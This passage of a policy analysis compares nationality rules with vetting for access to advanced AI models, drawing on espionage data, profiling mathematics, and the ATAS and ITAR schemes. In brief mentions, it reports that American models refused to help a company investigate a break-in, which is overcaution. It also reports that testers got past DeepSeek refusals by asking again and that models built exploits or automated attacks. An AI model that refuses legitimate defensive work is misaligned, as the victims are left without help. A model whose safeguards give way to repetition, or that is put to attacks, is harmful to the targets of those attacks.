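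The order also hurt American customers, including Legion LegalTech, the start-up that sued over it. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to plan for similar restrictions on any leading model, and warned that switching to a permitted model could require new checks on data handling and contracts.

In August, five Democratic senators warned in a letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that customers would protect themselves by choosing Chinese or other foreign models. As evidence, they cited a Chinese lab on a US export blacklist whose share price roughly doubled after the order. They also cited a company that OpenAI models had broken into during a test, which had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because American models refused to help.

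Neither example shows customers leaving because of the nationality rule. The share price reflects investors' expectations, and other news may have moved it. The second company turned to a Chinese model because of refusals, a problem that Anthropic's stricter filter could make worse. The senators' reasoning is still sound, because a hospital or ministry that has lost a hosted model overnight has good reason to keep a substitute, and the US government cannot switch off a model whose weights the user holds. The order could therefore push foreign users towards systems that American providers do not control.

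### Government approval after June

On the day Lutnick eased the order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The company added that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

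The process is officially voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order states that it does not require licensing. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow this process.

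The progressive Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, therefore both describe the system as licensing in practice. The description fits the GPT-5.6 launch, because a company that had just seen Commerce shut off a rival's product could hardly treat the government's request as optional. But two cases within a month do not establish how officials treat every release. The administration's framework might settle the question. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but, according to the Center for American Progress, refused to make it public.

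Government influence over individual users appears narrower. When Anthropic lifted the shutdown, it was still coordinating with officials over foreign Glasswing partners' access to Mythos, even though that access no longer required a licence. By October it was taking applications for Mythos models with no published US citizenship requirement, and it involved the government only in reviews for the most specialised tier.

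Before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous release, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The five senators asked for something similar in August, including published criteria, a chance for companies to rebut the evidence, and a way to appeal. They also asked whether the administration would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no national-security risk.

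## What citizenship reveals about risk

A rule that excludes foreigners improves security only if foreigners are more likely than citizens to do harm and cannot easily get a citizen to act for them. Most of the evidence on both points comes from records of people caught spying on the United States. Those records cover people who could reach American secrets or goods directly, so they are a better guide to an AI lab's staff than to the users abroad who lost access under the June 2026 order.

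### American citizens who spied

The longest-running dataset belongs to the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used it to study 209 US citizens who committed espionage or closely related offences. Of these, 159 were citizens by birth and 50 were naturalised.

| Began spying | Native-born | Naturalised | Naturalised share | Had no clearance | Divided loyalties among the motives |
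|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 53 | 15 | 22% | 12 | 17 |
| 1980–1989 | 62 | 12 | 16% | 21 | 18 |
| 1990–2015 | 44 | 23 | 34% | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 159 | 50 | 24% | 62 | 65 |

Naturalised citizens made up less than a tenth of the US population throughout this period, so they were overrepresented among the spies. Among people who began spying after 1989, divided loyalties also played a part more often for naturalised citizens (17 of 23) than for native-born ones (13 of 44).

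Still, three-quarters of the 209 were born American, and some of them were devoted to a foreign cause. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife, Gwendolyn, spied for Cuba for about 30 years without pay. A citizens-only rule would not have excluded either of them.

The study leaves out non-citizens altogether, so it cannot show whether foreigners are more dangerous than Americans.

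### Rates by country of birth

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021), a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, counts 1,485 people, including foreigners, whom the authorities identified as spies on US soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 (59.9%) were born abroad, 583 (39.3%) were born in the United States and 12 were of unknown origin.

The count of 1,485 spies uses a very broad definition of "spy". More than half had broken arms export laws, and many of those were gun-runners who supplied Mexican drug cartels. The table excludes the arms offenders, leaving 670 people. The last column compares each group's rate with that of native-born Americans.

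| Born in | Identified spies | Chance per person per year | Compared with native-born |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million | 1 |
| All other countries | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million | 5 times |
| India | 14 | 1 in 5.1 million | 5 times |
| South Korea | 9 | 1 in 4.0 million | 6 times |
| Russia | 19 | 1 in 919,000 | 28 times |
| Taiwan | 27 | 1 in 785,000 | 33 times |
| China | 121 | 1 in 614,000 | 42 times |
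| Iran | 60 | 1 in 168,000 | 153 times |

Rates vary much more among foreign countries than between foreigners as a whole and Americans. A rule that treats all foreigners alike, as the June order did, ignores most of the information in the table. The rates also do not consistently follow alliances, since people born in Taiwan, a US partner, have a rate close to that of people born in China.

When the arms offenders are included, people born in France, Britain, Japan and Canada were even less likely than native-born Americans to be identified as spies. That comparison understates the risk from these groups because Nowrasteh adds each year's visitors to the resident population, so a British tourist who spends a week in Florida counts as much as an immigrant who lives there all year. The same method probably understates the risk from all foreign-born residents, whatever their country of birth.

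These figures are also based on birthplace, not citizenship. An engineer who left China as a child and became a US citizen decades ago counts as Chinese in the table but would count as American under a nationality rule.

### What distorts the counts

Both datasets contain only people the authorities detected. A trained intelligence officer is more likely to escape detection than a scientist who has never spied before. Nowrasteh suggests that China relies heavily on such amateurs, which would raise the number of Chinese-born people who get caught.

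The number also depends on where investigators look. Counting arms offenders, the authorities identified 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. China may have spied more, and more Chinese people had moved to the United States, but the government was also paying more attention. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018) quotes the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, describing China's use of professors, scientists and students "in almost every field office". Prosecutors under pressure to find spies may charge people with false statements or tax offences they would otherwise have ignored. They may also be more lenient with people who spy for friendly countries. The US government thought Israel was spying heavily in the mid-1990s but rarely prosecuted anyone for it.

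Some of the people counted may be innocent, since Nowrasteh includes defendants who had not yet stood trial. An appeal court overturned the trade-secrets conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Russian-born programmer who had been sentenced to eight years.

Access to secrets distorts the figures in both directions. The United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and about two-thirds of the spies in Herbig's study held a clearance when they began spying. Foreigners therefore have fewer chances to steal government secrets, and their low numbers in such cases do not prove they would be safe with access. Native-born Americans were 139 of the 274 people who spied on the government, excluding arms offences.

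With company secrets, the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because Chinese immigrants are especially likely to work in science and engineering. If birthplace made no difference to honesty and a third of a company's engineers were born in China, they would still commit about a third of its thefts. An AI lab would need to know the rate among people with access to valuable technology, which neither dataset provides.

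### The case for using citizenship

Correcting for all this might greatly shrink the 42-fold gap between people born in China and native-born Americans, but it is unlikely to eliminate it, and there are reasons to expect a real difference.

One reason citizenship may indicate risk is that it can carry legal duties to a foreign state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Anthropic cited the same kind of legal duty when it cut off Chinese-owned companies. A US court would not enforce that duty against a Chinese citizen working as an engineer in California, but Chinese officials may be able to put pressure on the engineer through property, career plans or family in China.

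The Chinese state has used threats to relatives to put pressure on people abroad. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official in New Jersey return to China. People behind the campaign had brought the official's elderly father from China to convey a threat. The campaign did not seek secrets, but an intelligence service could apply the same pressure to someone with access to model weights.

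Coercion is rare in the record of American spies, however. Herbig found it among the motives of seven people who began spying before 1980 and of hardly anyone who began later, and it was never a main motive after 1979. It mostly involved threats against relatives in communist Eastern Europe or threats to reveal that someone was gay. This is only partly reassuring, because the study omits non-citizens, who may have more family within a foreign government's reach.

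Citizenship is also easy to check once someone has produced the right document. When the concern is a rival state, the strongest argument for using citizenship is that background checks are weakest where that state controls the evidence. An American investigator cannot freely interview an applicant's former neighbours in Shanghai or rely on Chinese police records, and a nationality rule requires neither.

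Citizenship is a poor measure of a person's exposure to pressure from a foreign government. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese engineer who becomes a US citizen loses Chinese citizenship but may still have parents in Shanghai. A Chinese citizen with a green card remains subject to China's intelligence law, but the June order did not cover green-card holders. Asking about close relatives and financial ties abroad addresses this risk more directly, though applicants can lie.

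### Rare spies and substitute recruits

Even in the groups with high rates, hardly anyone spies. With arms offences included, the yearly chance that the authorities would identify a Chinese-born person as a spy was about 1 in 404,000. At that rate, a lab with 500 Chinese-born employees would have one identified spy every 800 years on average.

A leading AI lab is a far more attractive target than the average workplace, and many spies go undetected, so suppose the true rate at the lab is 100 times higher. The lab would then expect one spy about every eight years, and excluding all 500 people would mean losing about 4,000 person-years of honest work for each spy kept out. A lab might accept that loss to protect its weights, but probably not to protect an ordinary product plan.

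People born in China were 16 times as likely as the average person to be identified spies. The hypothetical background check in the earlier base-rate calculation was a much stronger predictor, since the people it flagged were 90 times as likely as average to be malicious.

A foreign intelligence service can also recruit people whom a nationality rule does not cover. Nowrasteh lists 276 people who spied for China, again including arms offenders:

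| Born in | Spies for China | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 171 | 62% |
| United States | 65 | 24% |
| Taiwan | 20 | 7% |
| Elsewhere | 20 | 7% |

A bar on everyone born in China would have missed 105 of them, even if China had not changed its recruiting in response. A bar on Chinese citizens would probably have missed more, because some of the 171 born in China had become US citizens.

No such rule would have stopped Benjamin Bishop, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who worked as a contractor at the Pacific Command in Hawaii. According to Herbig, Bishop, who held a top-secret clearance, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information, including nuclear war plans. He received a sentence of more than seven years.

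Substitution makes recruitment harder for the spy service. A stranger may report the approach to the FBI, and Americans with no tie to China may want more money. A nationality rule could therefore prevent some spying. It would do less to keep foreigners away from a hosted model, because resellers already supply other people's accounts on a large scale.

### How much more often to check a riskier group

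William Press, a computational scientist, showed that checking members of a riskier group more often, in proportion to their risk, can waste effort. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers a population of *N* people, exactly one of whom is a wrongdoer. Person *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of being that wrongdoer. The authorities check people one at a time, choosing person *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and keep no record of whom they have already cleared.

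If each check selects person *i* with probability *qᵢ*, it takes 1/*qᵢ* checks on average to reach that person. The expected number of checks needed to find the wrongdoer is the sum of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ* over everyone, where *pᵢ* is the probability that person *i* is the wrongdoer. Because the *qᵢ* must add up to 1, checking one person more often means checking others less. The sum is smallest when each *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*. If one person is 100 times as likely as another to be the wrongdoer, the authorities should check that person 10 times as often.

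Suppose ten people in a group of 1,000 are each 100 times as risky as each of the other 990. If one person in the group does wrong, there is about a 50% chance that the person is one of the ten.

| How the authorities choose | Share of checks that fall on the ten | Average checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1% | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 9% | 597 |

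Checking people in proportion to their risk does no better than choosing them at random. Half the checks go to the same ten people, at least nine of whom are innocent, and if the wrongdoer is among the other 990, the authorities take a very long time to find them. The square-root rule gives the ten extra attention without neglecting everyone else.

If the 42-fold gap reflected true risk, a lab that randomly spot-checked its staff's computer use should check Chinese-born employees about 6.5 times as often as native-born ones. If biased enforcement had doubled the apparent gap, the right figure would be about 4.6 times. The rule uses the square root of the risk ratio, so errors in the risk estimate have less effect on how often each group is checked.

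Press also considers wrongdoers whom a check may miss. Someone who is four times as hard to recognise as another equally risky person should be checked twice as often. This is a reason to keep checking people with clean records and the right passport, since a professional spy would try to look like one of them.

The result depends on accurate risk estimates and on repeated checks that do not take earlier ones into account. It also assumes that the adversary does not respond by recruiting from the group that gets less attention.

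In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng challenged the use of this result for airport security. He argues that a bomber has to get through only once, so the authorities should minimise the chance of missing the bomber at that checkpoint, not the average time to detection. The best strategy is then to check the riskiest people first until capacity runs out.

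Meng gives an example with 880 passengers, one of whom is a terrorist, and enough staff to check 220. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the terrorist, 200 have a 0.25% chance, and the other 640 have about a 0.016% chance. The terrorist escapes 75% of the time if staff choose at random, about 34% under the square-root rule, and 15% if staff check the riskiest 220. But when the authorities get many chances to catch the same person, the best strategy for preventing escape moves towards checking everyone equally.

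Someone who can copy a model's weights is like the bomber, because they need to succeed only once. A distiller who sends requests for months gives the provider many chances to catch them. Press's setting is closer to this case, except that a provider can remember which accounts it has already examined.

Neither calculation justifies a ban. Both apply to checks that briefly inconvenience innocent people and then clear them, whereas a ban shuts out every harmless member of the group without clearing anyone. Meng also leaves out how terrorists might exploit a predictable rule, and a published ban on certain passports is highly predictable.

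### What the United States could lose

The US AI industry depends heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a count by MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, in which 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. MacroPolo's edition for 2022 gave 38% as the share among top researchers at US institutions, so the 38% that Just Security cites may describe that narrower group.

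Neither number measures the share a nationality rule would exclude, because many of these researchers have become US citizens or permanent residents. But a rule could also drive away people it does not cover, if they have a spouse on a visa or expect the next rule to be stricter. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had considered barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected.

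The best evidence on such effects comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. By the end of 2019 it had claimed credit for prosecuting 30 people who had spied on US soil, 21 of them born in China. Nowrasteh classifies 12 of the 30 cases as economic espionage or conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Others involved smuggling, visa fraud or a false tax return. Four of the 30 people were native-born Americans, all of them white, and two of those four were retired intelligence officers.

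The programme frightened many scientists who had not been accused of anything. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving. A 2024 summary of related work by Stanford University's centre on China's economy reports that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after the programme began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China.

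Research output also suffered when the National Institutes of Health ran a parallel campaign to investigate scientists with undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, found that American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

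Fear of prosecution is not the only possible cause. The pandemic disrupted travel and joint research in the same years, and China was offering returning scientists money and laboratories. People who felt strongly may also have been more likely to answer the survey. These studies cover universities, which pay much less than AI labs, so lab employees might be more willing to stay. But unlike a ban on access, the Initiative left nearly all Chinese scientists in their jobs.

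Nowrasteh weighed the damage from spies against the cost of exclusion and concluded that the threat did not justify banning travel and immigration from China, but did justify excluding suspected spies. The Cato Institute favours open immigration, and the analysis predates the most valuable AI models. Nowrasteh's conclusion is reasonable for a whole population, but it does not settle who should be able to copy a model's weights.

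### The most sensitive posts

Supporters of nationality rules can reply that all these drawbacks are worth accepting where one theft could do great harm. The history of industrial espionage gives them some support. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, whose work Nowrasteh summarises, studied East German spying on West German industry from 1970 to 1989. They estimated that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A relatively small number of high-quality secrets produced most of the gain.

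East Germany eventually found West German technology too advanced for its factories to use. Model weights are easier to use, because a thief with enough suitable chips can run the model without knowing how to train it.

US law already restricts access to some technology by nationality. A Just Security article notes that exceptions in the export rules let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The government's policy is to refuse licences to share weapons-related technical data with them. A lab may therefore have to keep Chinese employees out of tests that try to make a model reveal how to build a weapon. The article recommends limiting the exclusion to that work and letting them use the models for everything else.

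A narrow bar like this is much easier to defend than a general one. If 50 jobs at a lab of 2,000 people involve direct access to the weights, and Chinese citizens hold ten of them, the lab has to move ten people to other work rather than dismiss hundreds. It may still lose someone it cannot replace. It also has to vet the other 40, because nearly a quarter of the known spies for China were born in the United States.

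The case for barring applicants by nationality is strongest when a theft would be irreversible and the lab cannot check an applicant's past in a hostile country. Neither condition applies to a Canadian lawyer using a hosted model, because the weights stay on the provider's servers and Canadian authorities can help verify the lawyer's record.

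## Vetting and nationality rules compared on the same cases

The Canadian lawyer is an easy case. Five harder hypothetical applicants show where vetting and nationality rules each go wrong. All five apply for a hosted model that writes exploits with few refusals. The reader knows what each applicant intends, but the provider does not.

The three rules are an identity check alone, an identity check with vetting, and a citizenship rule. The citizenship rule admits only companies registered in the United States and people who prove they are US citizens.

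| Applicant | Intends harm | Identity check only | Identity check with vetting | US citizens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer at a Dutch hospital | No | Admitted | Admitted after a delay | Wrongly excluded |
| US citizen secretly working for a foreign service | Yes | Wrongly admitted | Probably wrongly admitted | Wrongly admitted |
| Chinese doctoral researcher at a US lab | No | Admitted | Could go either way | Wrongly excluded |
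| US-registered front for a foreign AI company | Yes | Wrongly admitted | Refused if the checker finds the owner | Wrongly admitted |
| Open-source maintainer who will not give a name | No | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly excluded, unless a credential can prove citizenship anonymously |

The citizen spy can get past all three rules, with a real passport, a clean record and the approved nationality. Vetting is the most likely of the three to find debts or unexplained trips, but Ames, Montes and Hanssen all spied for years while holding clearances. Monitoring how the spy uses the model is more likely to catch them.

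The front company passes the identity check because its American director is a real person with a real driving licence, and it passes the citizenship rule because it is registered in Delaware. Vetting would include a search for the company's owner. It could also compare the customer's stated purpose with its line of business, though Avellar and Grunewald rate that check's effectiveness as low in the chip trade. A determined front company can also stage evidence. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used dummy servers to hide smuggling to China. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

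Vetting would probably clear the hospital engineer once the hospital had confirmed the job. The Chinese researcher is harder to assess. The lab can confirm the project, but an American checker may not be able to confirm much in China, and may not know how much weight to give to parents living there or a Chinese government scholarship. A cautious checker would wrongly refuse this researcher, and the citizenship rule is certain to do the same.

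The maintainer of a free program that many companies use is the only applicant whom a citizenship rule might treat better than vetting does. A digital credential could prove that the maintainer is American without revealing a name, but nobody can search the records of a person they cannot identify. A provider could instead consider years of public work on the program, but a patient attacker can build the same kind of history. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. A contributor known only as Jia Tan had added it after spending more than two years gaining the project's trust.

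These five cases are not a representative sample of applicants, and they omit the one the citizenship rule is best at stopping, a foreign intelligence officer who applies with a genuine foreign passport. The rule always excludes that officer, while vetting does so only if it uncovers the tie to an intelligence service. How much this matters depends on how often such officers apply in their own names when they could use a reseller or an American recruit.

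### The argument for nationality rules

The case for a nationality rule rests on four claims:

1. The main danger comes from hostile states.
2. Citizenship tracks that danger well enough.
3. Providers can apply the rule quickly.
4. Exclusion denies hostile states the capability.

States can do more with a strong model than most criminals can. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. But a criminal gang can also shut down a hospital. The worst outcomes, such as a long campaign against a power grid, probably still require a state's resources. That supports a rule against a few hostile states, but it doesn't justify also excluding Canadians and Japanese.

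In 2011, the United States changed how foreign companies decide which employees may handle American military technology. The US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) records that one commenter wanted to keep the test based on nationality or place of birth, citing the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, three engineers convicted in cases involving technology for China. The department replied that all three were naturalised US citizens, so the change would not have affected their cases. It added that all three would have failed its new test, which concerns contacts with certain countries. Such a failure is easier to establish after a trial, when investigators have already uncovered the contacts.

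A nationality rule can be useful even if it misses some people, because it can make spies harder to recruit. This argument is stronger for lab staff than for users of a hosted model, who can get access through a reseller.

Nationality rules are faster to apply than vetting once applicants have the right documents, because checking citizenship can take minutes while investigating someone's life takes weeks. But Anthropic lacked those documents for most users in June. A provider could prepare by collecting proof of citizenship in advance, though this would mean demanding it from millions of harmless users.

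The weakest argument for nationality restrictions is that they deny the capability to the people they exclude. Anthropic did not sell access in China, yet the distillation campaigns collected millions of answers from its models. Supporters can reply that delay and expense are worth imposing even if some people get through. That is a reasonable defence of an imperfect rule against a particular adversary, but a weaker reason to exclude every other foreigner.

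### The argument for vetting

The case for vetting also rests on four claims:

1. The danger lies in particular people and organisations.
2. Checks can find it.
3. Providers or governments can run the checks at scale.
4. People wrongly refused can appeal.

A person with no wish to do harm can still become dangerous if a government threatens their parents. Supporters of nationality rules can therefore argue that the danger comes from a state's power over a person, whatever that person is like. But vetters can assess that power too, by asking applicants about their family and financial ties abroad.

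Whether vetting finds dangerous applicants depends on what officials can verify. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) vets many foreign researchers before they may work in sensitive fields. *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, the British foreign ministry's (FCDO) guidance to applicants, says that officials compare applications with academic and official records and treat anything they cannot confirm as false. This makes lying harder, but officials may be unable to reach any records for an honest applicant from a country at war, and an intelligence service can supply convincing false ones. Defenders of vetting can reply that monitoring can catch some of the people the first check misses.

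Individual vetting is practical only for small groups. A minister said ATAS received about 35,000 applications in 2025, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of a parliamentary debate, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*. At that rate, vetting 100 million users would take more than 2,800 years. Vetting 10,000 applicants for a company's most dangerous model would take between three and four months, and more staff could shorten that.

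Appeals against vetting decisions are often weak. Applicants refused under ATAS can appeal by email, but the guidance includes no deadline for a decision and no commitment to give reasons. Officials may have good grounds for protecting secret intelligence, but applicants who do not know why they were refused will struggle to correct a mistake. Even a weak appeal gives a wrongly refused engineer a chance to correct an error about their record, whereas the Dutch engineer excluded by a citizenship rule has no error to correct because their nationality is recorded accurately.

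### What refused applicants can use instead

Both arguments also depend on the claim that people a provider refuses cannot get similar capability elsewhere. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cast doubt on that claim. Researchers measure how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different general index. Two other comparisons cover hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses short tasks and simulated networks, while *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by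 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index of cyber tests.

| Measured by | Date (2026) | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 93 days |

The 93-day lag is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American access rule cannot keep the strongest open-weight model from anyone, because a Chinese company has already published it.

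Some tests show a larger gap. CAISI, the US government's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, while UK AISI put it five months behind on its short hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen.

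A refusal can still delay someone's access to the strongest hacking models by months. UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match April's jump in ability from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models.

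Models that anyone can download are already dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight models can also be cheaper and less restricted. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it came closest to matching. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. An attacker whom Anthropic turns away can therefore use a somewhat weaker model with no provider monitoring its use.

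Substitute models are less useful to distillers and weight thieves than to ordinary attackers. A company that already has a model near the open-weight frontier needs answers from a better one, and a thief wants weights that the owner has not published. Refusing them access can therefore achieve more than refusing an ordinary attacker, provided that they cannot get it through resellers.

UK AISI describes the lag as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A citizenship rule would take that chance away from the Dutch hospital without stopping attackers from using open-weight models later. Slow vetting would also reduce the time to prepare. If the lag is four to seven months, a six-week check uses up between a fifth and a third of it, so a provider that wants to help defenders has to vet them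 quickly.

Exclusion may also drive foreign customers permanently to open-weight models. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Price may have influenced those choices as much as fear of losing access to American models.

### Screening for foreign contacts

Governments already combine nationality rules with vetting. The schemes described here apply to foreigners, so a provider that copied them would still need ownership checks and monitoring to catch front companies and spies who are citizens.

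One such scheme is part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on arms exports. A foreign company that receives American military technology may need further approval before sharing it with employees who hold another nationality. Before the 2011 change, many companies told the State Department that treating staff differently by nationality created heavy paperwork and conflicted with human rights laws in their countries.

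Section 126.18, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, offers a way around this problem for unclassified technology. A company that local law prevents from using an exemption based on nationality can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen the employee itself. The screening covers "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions, such as regular travel, business ties, a home or a salary there, or continuing contact with their nationals. The employee also signs a non-disclosure agreement. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request.

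This section does not bar anyone for nationality alone, but the department presumes a risk if an employee has substantive contacts with people from certain countries, including China. It said in 2011 that harmless family ties or travel would not automatically disqualify an employee, but that contact with foreign officials would call for closer scrutiny.

The employer makes the decision. DDTC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the State Department office that runs the rules, calls the standard discretionary and tells companies to ask for a ruling only as a last resort. Two employers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same engineer with parents in Shanghai. Because employers keep the records, there are no public figures on how many people are screened or refused, or how long decisions take.

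An AI company could adapt this approach by approving the Dutch hospital as a customer and letting it screen its own staff. The burden would be modest, since under Section 126.18 an employer has to screen only people who need access and have no clearance. The AI company would need the right to inspect the screening records, in case a customer approved everyone without checking them. This approach would not help the maintainer, who has no employer to do the screening. In 2011 the State Department also left out universities and most contract workers. It justified leaving out the contract workers by arguing that companies have more reason to examine long-term employees carefully.

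### Exceptions for partner countries

The ITAR has a simpler exemption for regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. They must be in one of those countries or the United States when they receive the technology, and in most cases they or their employer must have signed an agreement to protect it. The exemption requires no application, so it has no waiting time or refusal rate.

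The United States loosens its arms export rules for its closest allies. A State Department rule that became final in December 2025 exempts many arms transfers to Australia and Britain from licensing, except for technology on an exclusion list. It also speeds up licence decisions for those two countries and Canada. Under another part of Section 126.18, certain Australian and British citizens who also hold another nationality can receive classified items if they have a high enough clearance.

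The EAR contains exceptions for partner countries too. A company that wants to share controlled technology with an employee these exceptions don't cover has to apply for an individual licence. According to Just Security, officials assess the employee's CV for the risk of diversion, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until the officials decide. For a lab with hundreds of Chinese staff, this is practical only if few of them need controlled information.

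A model provider with a similar exception could admit the Dutch engineer after only a passport check and reserve its investigators for other applicants. It would first need a list of partner countries, and governments do not agree on one. The ITAR exemption includes Turkish nationals, because Turkey belongs to NATO, but not Singaporeans, while ATAS does the reverse.

Dual nationality is harder to check. An Iranian-Canadian fails the ITAR test, which requires nationality "exclusively" of partner countries, but a Canadian passport does not show the Iranian nationality. The provider would have to trust the applicant's answer or investigate. An exclusion list would be easier to copy than the nationality test. For example, a provider could let users in partner countries send requests to a model but never give them its weights.

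### Britain's clearance for foreign researchers

ATAS exempts nationals of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and every EU member. It also exempts people with permanent permission to live in Britain. A dual national needs only one exempt nationality, so the Iranian-Canadian can skip the check with a valid Canadian passport and a visa linked to it.

Most other foreigners who want to do postgraduate study or research in a sensitive field need a certificate before they start. The application is free. Applicants list their studies, jobs, publications and funding, name two referees and describe the planned work. A student who changes supervisor, or a researcher whose project changes, has to apply again. Applicants who are refused have to wait 90 days before reapplying for the same work at the same institution.

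The FCDO received 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025, and 670 of them took longer than 30 working days, according to its *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). It rejected about 3% of applications in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026). At 35,000 applications a year, that rate would mean about 1,000 refusals. The number of dangerous people among those refused is unknown, and officials also refuse applications that are incomplete or that they cannot verify.

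Outsiders cannot test the scheme for bias either, because the FCDO refused to publish the results for Chinese applicants, citing national security. A minister called the scheme "country-agnostic" in a parliamentary answer (FCDO, 2023), which is hard to reconcile with its list of 38 exempt countries.

Student applications once took an average of 53 working days, according to a survey by the Russell Group of research universities reported in Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’* (2023). The ministry now says it processes 98% of applications within 30 working days, though it still advises applicants to allow at least 30.

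The remaining delays can do harm. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, told the Commons in January 2026 that some people had waited up to six months. Delays affected the start dates of about a tenth of the university's ATAS students. A Syrian researcher who was renewing a visa missed a parent's funeral while waiting for permission to travel, and learned that leaving Britain would mean restarting the visa and ATAS applications. A minister said that officials completed the check in about 14 days once they knew of the case, so the ministry can speed up individual checks.

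A similar scheme for AI models would need a government office to judge applicants, because a private provider cannot search intelligence records. The provider would have to collect a description of each applicant's work, withhold access until a certificate arrived, and require a new certificate if the work changed. The scheme could suit the Chinese doctoral researcher, whose project lasts for years and whose supervisor can describe it. It would suit a hospital under attack only if the hospital already had a certificate or the office could decide within hours.
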